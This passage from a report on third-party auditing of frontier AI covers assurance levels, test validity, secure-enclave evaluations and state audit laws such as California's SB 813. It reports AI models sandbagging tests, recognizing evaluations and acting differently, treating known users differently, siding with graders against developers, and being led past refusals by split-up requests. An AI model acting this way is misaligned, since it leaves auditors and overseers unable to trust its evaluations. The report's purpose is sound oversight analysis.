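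The claim could still be false for a product outside the sample, such as a version with weaker filters for one large customer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error," in which an auditor wrongly extends a correct finding about one part of a company to the whole. Another example is a model that refuses a dangerous request made in one conversation but helps someone who splits it into innocent-looking questions across several.

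An AAL-3 auditor would know about every version of the model and get an alert when someone relaxed a filter. Records of how the company used its computing power would make it hard to hide a major training run. The auditor would also examine how well the company protects the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without filters. But someone might have tampered with the monitoring, or safeguards across the industry might share an undiscovered weakness.

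At AAL-4, auditors would assume the developer might be secretly running an unfiltered copy of the model. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. These measures would make a secret copy very hard to hide, but a new way of getting past the filters might still work on the copy everyone knows about.

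The higher levels therefore add more certainty about the company's honesty than about how well its safeguards work, which an auditor can't judge without a good test, even with access to every chip.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure under conditions like those in real use. Many tests of AI do this badly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. Across 17 text models, disclosure rates in reply to direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the model explained only 10–18%, so an auditor who used a narrow set of artificial questions could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

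Wording could matter as much in a test of safeguards against biological weapons, because scientists may write test requests in technical language that the filters recognize, while a real attacker might write something vaguer. Answering questions is also different from helping someone succeed in a laboratory. A model could fail a written test and still be useful to a person with some training, or pass it and be little help with the practical work.

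A model may score low on a test of dangerous ability because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator did not prompt it well enough, or because it is "sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). Access to the model's internal workings can help with the last two, which is one reason AAL-2 requires more than ordinary queries.

Auditors can reduce some of these problems by writing down, before they see any results, what they will measure and what would count as success. Researchers in other sciences call this preregistration. It prevents an auditor from choosing a flattering measure afterward, but it doesn't help if the planned measure is poor.

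### When a finding expires

A finding about safeguards can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because the responses users get also depend on the filters, the model's hidden instructions, the tools it can use and the information saved about each user. If a company added web search the month after the audit, the auditor's 300 requests would provide little evidence of how well the safeguards worked with the new tool.

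Brundage and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, new reviews after major changes, and an examination of governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or be downgraded when one of them changed. Under a similar rule already used in aviation, an organization must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets its requirements.

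It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should require a new audit, and there is no agreed threshold. Developers adjust their products far more often than aircraft makers do, so a certificate that was suspended after every adjustment would hardly ever be valid. But if only a new model suspended it, a company could weaken its filters and keep the certificate.

### Models that recognize a test

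Evaluators have known for some time that models can tell when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its evaluators, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The evaluators called that test "somewhat clumsy." But The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a broader study by Apollo Research and the training program MATS, which covered 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

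A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also behave differently depending on who is asking, as Transluce reported in August 2026. In that study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated whether they could solve hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests, all tasks in which the user's identity should have made no difference.

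With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also gave them grades that were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. On average, it didn't refuse their borderline requests less often, but it treated some individuals quite differently. One prominent Anthropic researcher received substantive help 8.1 points more often than an ordinary user, while a well-known academic received it 13 points less often.

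The effect extended beyond Claude. When the team tried the Anthropic researcher's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 made less confident predictions, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. An auditor would have had trouble noticing the effect by reading the models' reasoning. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in under 1% of trials and suspecting a test in 1.5%.

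Zhong and colleagues didn't catch a model hiding a dangerous ability, and they say that the behavior they found was not obviously harmful. A shift of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion. But an auditor testing safeguards against weapons wants to know how the model treats a malicious stranger. If the auditor logs in with a famous evaluator's email address, the model could appear safer or less safe than it would be with a stranger. Auditors can check for this by running the same requests through ordinary-looking accounts and comparing the answers. Made-up names and companies, which many safety tests use, wouldn't reveal how a model treats people it recognizes.

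Tests of the finished model may also come too late to detect some signs of scheming. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo expects these signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. In one of its experiments on an OpenAI model at different stages of training, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. This was one scenario in a model without safety training, so it may not be typical. Still, an auditor who saw only one of the two versions could not have known that the behavior was becoming more common.

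### How auditors can see secrets without spreading them

Deeper AI audits, like deeper arms inspections, require access to more secrets. Auditors have three main ways to protect those secrets, and each makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

The simplest way to let an auditor examine confidential material is to have them work at the company's offices or on a laptop the company has secured. The auditor may not be allowed to copy anything. The company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them sees it all. This method suits interviews and messy internal documents, which are hard to examine in any other way. But nobody outside can repeat the work, and the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens.

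Outsiders can also overestimate what an on-site visit covered. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on the Hugging Face break-in on the same day. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope, but a reader might have assumed from the timing that METR had confirmed OpenAI's account.

A second method is to write a full report for people who can keep secrets and a redacted one for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Readers of the summary then depend on the auditor's judgment about what they are missing. It helps a little to mark changes clearly, as METR did when it put curly brackets around agents' reasoning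 that OpenAI had insisted it paraphrase, and replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]" because OpenAI considered the rest confidential.

The third method lets the auditor run a test on secret material without seeing it. Normally, an evaluator has to send a company the questions used to test its model. The company might then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing an exam in advance. The evaluator could keep the questions private by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, which companies almost never hand over for frontier models.

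In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind tried a way around this with AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage directs, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, inside a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

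1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave.
2. Google and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved.
3. Google sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The chip keeps both encrypted in memory.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

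Each side may also want to hide parts of its own code. The design allows this if the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot fell short of this design in ways that weaken its credibility. Google couldn't rewrite all its code to use approved functions, so the evaluators had to accept some code that no outsider had inspected. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire, but Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. According to MINT Research, Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce one layer of the software. An evaluator who distrusted Google would want another company to run the computer.

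The enclave also can't establish that the questions are good, or that the model Google loaded is the one its customers use. The public didn't learn how safe the model was, because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence.

The 2026 test was still a real advance, because a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That is according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials. The enclave should add less than 5% to the computing work, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the bigger burden. But the 2026 test ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many, and auditors can't use an enclave to interview employees.

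### Which levels developers would accept voluntarily

Developers already volunteer for AAL-1, and some would probably accept much of AAL-2, as Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators suggests. The price is not a major obstacle for a company of Anthropic's size. Developers are more likely to worry about leaks, delays and embarrassing findings. Secure access can help only with leaks.

AAL-3 is much harder to imagine without legal powers. At that level, the auditor could examine any system or decision, someone other than the developer would pay, and an oversight body would read the full reports. A confident company might agree to all this by contract, but it could decline to renew when the findings became inconvenient. AAL-3 is meant to catch companies with something to hide, and they would have the most reason to refuse.

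The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of incidents like the Hugging Face one to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI provided some of this but kept the training of its models out of scope, which suggests where companies tend to stop cooperating. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. A voluntary auditor can publish that conclusion if its contract allows, whereas a regulator could fine the company or order it to open its records.

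Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits, because the auditors would need security clearances and the power to enforce their findings. Developers might still want AAL-4, because several say they would pause if their rivals did too, and each would need convincing evidence that the others had stopped. But a company would gain little by opening its data centers to auditors unless its rivals had to do the same.

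A legal requirement doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance, though. Illinois gives auditors no explicit right to test models, so an audit there might satisfy the law with less access to the model than AAL-1 provides. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, but in Illinois readers will have to work it out from the auditor's description of its methods.

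## Ways of combining private checking with public authority

A government can order a developer to open its records, but it may employ few people who can interpret them. Private evaluators often have this expertise but can't compel developers to give them access. Many proposals for AI assurance therefore try to combine private checking with public authority. Their supporters make several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

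### The case for combining them

One claim is that voluntary practice gives lawmakers methods that somebody has already tried. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew what standards outside testers should apply to AI, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted compulsory tests by qualified third parties. Safety frameworks had already gone from company policy to law, and embedded evaluators may follow, so the claim has a fair amount of support. But companies try out checks they find acceptable, and lawmakers who copy those checks also copy their gaps. Developers have published many safety frameworks, for example, but have shown little interest in letting someone else choose their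 auditors.

Supporters also argue that a law binds companies that wouldn't volunteer and protects careful companies from being undercut. But rivals that a state or national law doesn't cover can still undercut them.

A law may also affect whether companies keep their voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

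The findings on surveillance and threats are compatible, because a regulator can frequently inspect a whole industry without threatening anyone in particular. The researchers didn't assign plants to these conditions at random, so plants that made a commitment unprompted may have had managers who already cared more. Frontier AI developers also have little in common with factories that regulators have inspected for decades. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt promises that AI companies make while hardly any regulator is watching, or mainly to head off a law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement, and it seems to do least for the companies that most need to improve.

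Another argument is that private inspectors have the skills, while the state can impose sanctions. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) gives examples of the difference in skills and resources. In 1968, an association of American securities dealers inspected 45% of its members for breaches of federal rules. The next year, government inspectors reached 5.5% of the dealers who weren't members. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

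In these examples, companies and industry bodies inspected their own people, so they are better evidence of ability than of independence. Braithwaite thought companies were often better able than governments to police their own conduct, but not necessarily more willing. Adding state sanctions helps only if the evidence reaches the officials who can impose them, and in Illinois redactions could prevent that.

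The last claim is that several overseers are less likely to miss a problem than one is. Suppose an auditor and a government inspector each miss a serious flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. But if the inspector just reads the auditor's report, both will miss it about one time in five. Overseers of frontier AI are probably closer to the second case, because they depend on the same developers for evidence and often use similar tests. A second overseer can also make the first less active, as when America's nuclear regulator held back its own safety notices because the industry's institute had already sent warnings.

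### Three ways of dividing the work

Proposals that combine private checking and public authority differ mainly in who writes the detailed rules and whether a company can refuse to take part.

| | Enforced self-regulation | Regulatory market | Supported voluntary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the detailed rules** | Each company, with the state's approval | Licensed private regulators | Standards bodies and assurance firms |
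| **Who does most of the checking** | An inspection group inside the company | The private regulator that the company hires | An assurance firm, if the company hires one |
| **What the state does** | Approves the rules, checks the inspectors and punishes violations | Sets the required outcomes and licenses the regulators | Funds research and encourages standards and training |
| **Can a company refuse?** | No | No | Yes |

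### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite wanted to avoid the delay and red tape of detailed government rules without naively trusting companies to regulate themselves. Under his scheme, a frontier developer would write its own rules on, say, preventing its models from helping to make biological weapons. The rules might specify which tests each model must pass and who can stop a release. After citizens' groups had a chance to comment, a regulator would approve the rules or send them back for being too weak. It couldn't approve rules that fell below the legislature's minimum standards.

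The developer would then set up an independent inspection group from its own staff. If executives overruled the group's objection to a release, the group's director would have to tell the regulator or face criminal liability. Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that the group was independent and tough, partly by looking at how many rule-breakers the company had disciplined. Breaking the company's own rules would be an offense. The government would directly inspect companies too small to afford an inspection group.

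A regulator that approves each company's rules separately can demand more from those that can afford it. Braithwaite cites work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that making a uniform standard stricter can produce worse results overall. Suppose a mild rule would prevent 20 units of harm at each of ten companies, and all ten comply, for a total of 200. A stricter rule would prevent 40 units at each company that complied, but it costs so much that six companies prefer to risk the fine, and the total falls to 160.

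SB 53 and the Illinois act contain about half of this scheme. Both make a developer's self-written framework enforceable, but neither lets a regulator send a weak framework back, so an Illinois audit could confirm that a developer had faithfully followed a poor plan. Approving rules company by company would be expensive in an industry with thousands of firms but affordable with only a handful of frontier developers, though the regulator would need to know what a good framework looks like.

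Ten years later Ayres and Braithwaite revised the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* and set out a theory of when to punish. They pictured penalties as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. Warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution come above it, and suspending or revoking a company's license is at the narrow top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when it cooperates. Companies respond to persuasion because they know harsher penalties could follow. This is roughly consistent with what Short and Toffel found, since a regulator with such powers seldom has to threaten anyone explicitly.

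The pyramid works badly if steps are missing. A regulator that can only write letters or close a company down will mostly write letters, and companies will realize this. The Illinois act is weak at the top of the pyramid, because a rich developer that has paid a $3 million fine has little worse to expect. The FRONTIER Act would add a step near the top by letting the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model.

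### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes for-profit and nonprofit private regulators that compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the proposal. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as a minimum level of consumer access to credit, or as a principle, such as keeping the public confident that roads are safe. It then licenses several private regulators, which each set their own technical requirements for reaching those outcomes. Companies have to hire one of these regulators.

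Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper and more inventive without making it weaker. Private regulators can't compete by lowering their standards, because each must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its license. The scheme therefore depends on the government being able to measure those outcomes.

A government could judge a private regulator of road safety by counting injuries each year. Success at preventing an AI catastrophe would be much harder to measure. If a lax regulator's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 90% chance of none in five years, and the regulator's record would look perfect. Officials would have to judge it by near misses and repeat tests instead. *Regulatory Markets* accepts that governments would need enough expertise to evaluate private regulators and make the threat of losing a license realistic. So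 the government would need fewer experts under this scheme, but they would need the same level of expertise.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models how a population of AI companies and a population of private regulators adjust to each other over time. It warns governments against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior, because companies will learn to behave well under thorough regulators and cut corners under lax ones.

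Suppose, for illustration, that thorough checking costs a private regulator 10 and the government pays it 50 for each violation it catches. If the thorough regulator's client behaves, the regulator catches nothing and loses 10. A lax regulator also catches nothing but avoids the expense, so it does better. *Both eyes open* recommends paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have found. The thorough regulator would then earn 50 − 10 = 40. The lax one would earn 50 only if nobody discovered what it had missed, so it would earn less on average as long as the government found more than one in five missed violations. This scheme still requires the government to recheck regulators' work.

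### Britain's support for a voluntary market

The British government has tried to build up an assurance industry without requiring anyone to use it. In a 2021 roadmap, it set out to develop an effective AI assurance market over about five years by increasing demand, supporting standards, turning assurance into a recognized profession and bringing independent researchers closer to industry. Regulators would help by stating their requirements clearly enough for someone to check against them.

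By the time of the government's 2025 roadmap, an estimated 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK, though only 84 specialized in it. The government was still worried about quality, skills and assessors' access to information. It decided to bring together experts and industry bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and work out what skills assessors need, and it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It also considered certifying assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. Certifying assessors looked most promising, but the government thought it was too early for a formal scheme.

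This caution makes sense, because a government that certifies assessors before anyone knows which methods work may officially approve a bad one. Waiting also lets assessors gain experience before a law depends on them. But clients can still refuse assessors access, and the approach mainly helps buyers with some bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy a system without an assurance report, while a job applicant usually can't choose which software reads the application.

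### How California's SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market and ended closer to the British approach. It went through four main versions.

| Version | Who approves the private assessors | Who sets the standards | What approval means in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Each assessor, in its own plan | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
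| After an April 2025 hearing | The attorney general | Each assessor, above a state minimum | The court presumes that the developer took due care |
| Mid-2026, with committee amendments | A state agency | A new state commission | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Law since September 2026 | A state agency | Assessors propose their own methods | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

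In the first version, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers who obtained it would have received a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for meeting a stated condition. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have won a lawsuit only by showing intentional misconduct.

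The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticized the bill's certification scheme at length. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer. The certifiers would also have audited their own independence, and the attorney general couldn't have changed their plans. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify.

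Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Legislators later dropped the presumption too. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show a state commission taking over from the attorney general. By the summer of 2026, this commission was to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for companies that wanted to show they did substantially more. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to cybersecurity.

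On August 24 the legislature removed the commission and the duty to write standards from the bill, which the governor signed on September 9. Accounts of the law still differ on what it does. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes the commission in its summary, but the enacted text below the summary doesn't mention one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements," and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes a licensing process and audit standards.

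The enacted text is more modest. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. It must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to write a standard for how safe a model should be. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is qualified. Hiring an IVO is explicitly voluntary for developers.

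An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and funding. The law doesn't require them to publish their findings about any model, so outsiders may learn a good deal about the IVOs without learning anything about the systems they assess.

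### AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797

Governor Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, which sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a test of what a model can do, with no connection to a legal duty, probably wouldn't.

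Registered auditors can't have interests that would reasonably impair their independence or audit their own work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company being audited in the previous 12 months. Their reports must disclose any evidence or access the auditors lacked, which would help readers see how deep an audit went. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require it to publish the report.

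The legislature weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards automatically satisfy the independence rules. If the agency finds that one of these accountants has broken the law, the accountant's existing board investigates.

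Registration proves little about competence, because auditors give the state a description of their services, certifications and standards but don't have to pass an examination. The state must say prominently that it doesn't endorse them. The register is more useful for reporting misconduct and removing auditors who break the rules. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

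Virginia has moved more slowly. HB 797 would originally have let IVOs apply for a license from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directed a legislative commission to study whether such a framework was feasible and report by November 1, 2026. The commission had to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework. Virginia therefore doesn't yet license AI auditors under this act, although some descriptions suggest that it does.

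### Lenient auditors and legal shields

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients, and that the attorney general might lack the capacity to oversee them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this danger is real when the company chooses and pays its auditor. Supporters of licensed auditors reply that a lenient auditor can lose its license. That would be a strong deterrent if officials rechecked enough audits to find the lenient auditors. SB 813 lists good grounds for removing an IVO but doesn't require the agency to repeat any of the IVO's tests.

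A safe harbor makes lenient certification more harmful. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $4 million, so it takes the precaution. With complete immunity, the precaution saves it nothing, and it has no financial reason to act apart from protecting its reputation. Even a presumption of due care could change the decision. If it halved the victims' chance of winning, the precaution would save only $2 million, less than it costs.

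Defenders of safe harbors answer that the certifier would demand the precaution. Legal protection could also persuade developers to accept far more scrutiny than they otherwise would, and a certifier can prevent an accident, whereas a court usually acts afterward. The committee replied that no certifier can anticipate every precaution, especially for systems that keep changing, and that a company facing lawsuits keeps looking for dangers after it has passed the test.

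The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. A company certified under strong standards can therefore cite them in court, and the group argued that victims shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's standards are weak. SB 813 now takes roughly this approach by making an audit relevant but not conclusive. A good audit still helps the developer, but a judge or jury can examine its quality.

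### Fragmented rules and unready methods

The strongest opposition to the final bill came from business. The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that California could end up with a system that departs from international standards. TechNet, another trade association, pointed to different IVO proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned of several conflicting sets of "best practices." A developer might then have to pay for several audits that cover much the same thing.

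SB 813 partly addresses this fragmentation. The agency has to align its criteria with existing standards as far as practicable, and can accept reports that a company has prepared to satisfy similar rules. But "as far as practicable" gives the agency a lot of discretion, and California can't make Ohio accept its auditors. A national scheme such as the FRONTIER Act would address the problem more fully, but it would also stop states from correcting its mistakes. Fragmentation is more a future risk than a current burden, because SB 813 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit.

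BSA also thought the law premature. It argued that California shouldn't designate people to verify AI systems until it had decided which uses of AI need outside verification. The year before, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other groups had opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for auditors' methods and conduct. Together, these objections would keep California from requiring audits until it had credible auditors, and from starting to identify credible auditors until it required audits. Starting with a voluntary scheme is a reasonable way to avoid this deadlock.

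However, BSA was right that the law barely specifies what makes an auditor good. It doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work or independently validated methods. The agency could add such conditions before 2028, but it could also designate an organization with an impressive staff and an untested method.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's criticisms of other schemes apply to SB 813 too. The bill leaves applicants to find reliable tests, though its working groups may help people agree on which risks matter most. Companies can also avoid it even more easily than New York City's hiring law, because participation is voluntary.

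BSA feared that companies would feel pressure to buy voluntary audits because a court may take them into account. It wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. That would be fair to a small company with a low-risk product, but for a large developer, such pressure may be the main reason a voluntary law has any effect.

### Capture, and who speaks for the public

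Regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, and adding private regulators gives an industry more people to influence. Several of the groups that opposed the 2025 version of SB 813 also objected to giving private bodies public authority with so little direction from the legislature. Their concern was partly practical, because the few organizations able to do the work would often help write the rules for it. Fathom was in this position in 2025, though an organization that wants to do the work may also know a lot about it.

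Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public-interest groups see the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and go to court when the regulator won't act. A company would then have to win over a group whose members want to find fault. SB 813 requires the agency to consult consumer, labor and civil society groups only "as appropriate," and its working groups must include AI companies' engineers and safety experts. Giving outside groups full access would be difficult for frontier AI because some of the information could help people build weapons. A few members with security clearance could see it, but the developer might then object to whichever members the group chose.

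### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Braithwaite mentioned aviation in 1982 as an early, partial example of enforced self-regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. These employees know the designs far better than officials could, and flying became much safer during the decades the FAA used this system. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected these employees itself, and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

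The new plane included software that could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The sensor readings were wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

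A congressional investigation found that the employees who acted for the FAA had conflicting loyalties. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt possible undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it and introduced penalties for companies that interfere with their work.

The case is a more direct warning about inspectors on the company's payroll than about outside auditors. Braithwaite's scheme includes some of the protections that were missing, most importantly a duty to report to the regulator when managers overrule the inspectors. But that duty wouldn't have revealed facts that the inspectors didn't know or that other employees concealed. The FAA needed enough engineers of its own to ask why the software depended on one sensor. An AI regulator that delegates nearly all its technical work could likewise lose the ability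 to judge whether the work is good, and it would probably find out only after an accident.

### The case for direct government inspection

Some critics want the state to do the checking itself. Government inspectors don't have to please the companies they check in order to be hired again. They can have legal powers to enter buildings and question staff, and security clearance to see secrets about weapons. If they do the job badly, voters at least know which government is responsible.

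The usual objection to government inspection, that there are too many companies and too few inspectors, is stronger for hiring software, which thousands of employers use, than for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. Placing officials inside private companies isn't new. America's nuclear regulator has long stationed its own inspectors permanently at power plants. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the head of the FAA admitted that his agency had been too hands-off. He put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and relied less on checking its paperwork.

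Pay is a bigger obstacle, though Britain's government has still recruited capable researchers to its AI Security Institute, some from leading AI companies. But the institute tests models with developers' permission, and developers might give less informal help to a regulator that could punish them. Official inspectors are also vulnerable to politics. A new administration can cut their budget or tell them to go easy on a favored company, whereas a private auditor with several clients may be able to keep working.

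The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Amodei calling for regulation modeled on the FAA, with government power to block or reverse a model's release and testing by qualified third parties. In an accompanying proposal, Anthropic suggests that the government might license evaluators and pay for them, directly or from a pooled fund, so that they don't depend on the companies they examine. This arrangement would leave much of the technical work in private hands but take the decision about release away from the developer. After the 737 MAX, a government adopting this model would have good reason to keep enough experts of its own to repeat some of the tests before allowing a release.
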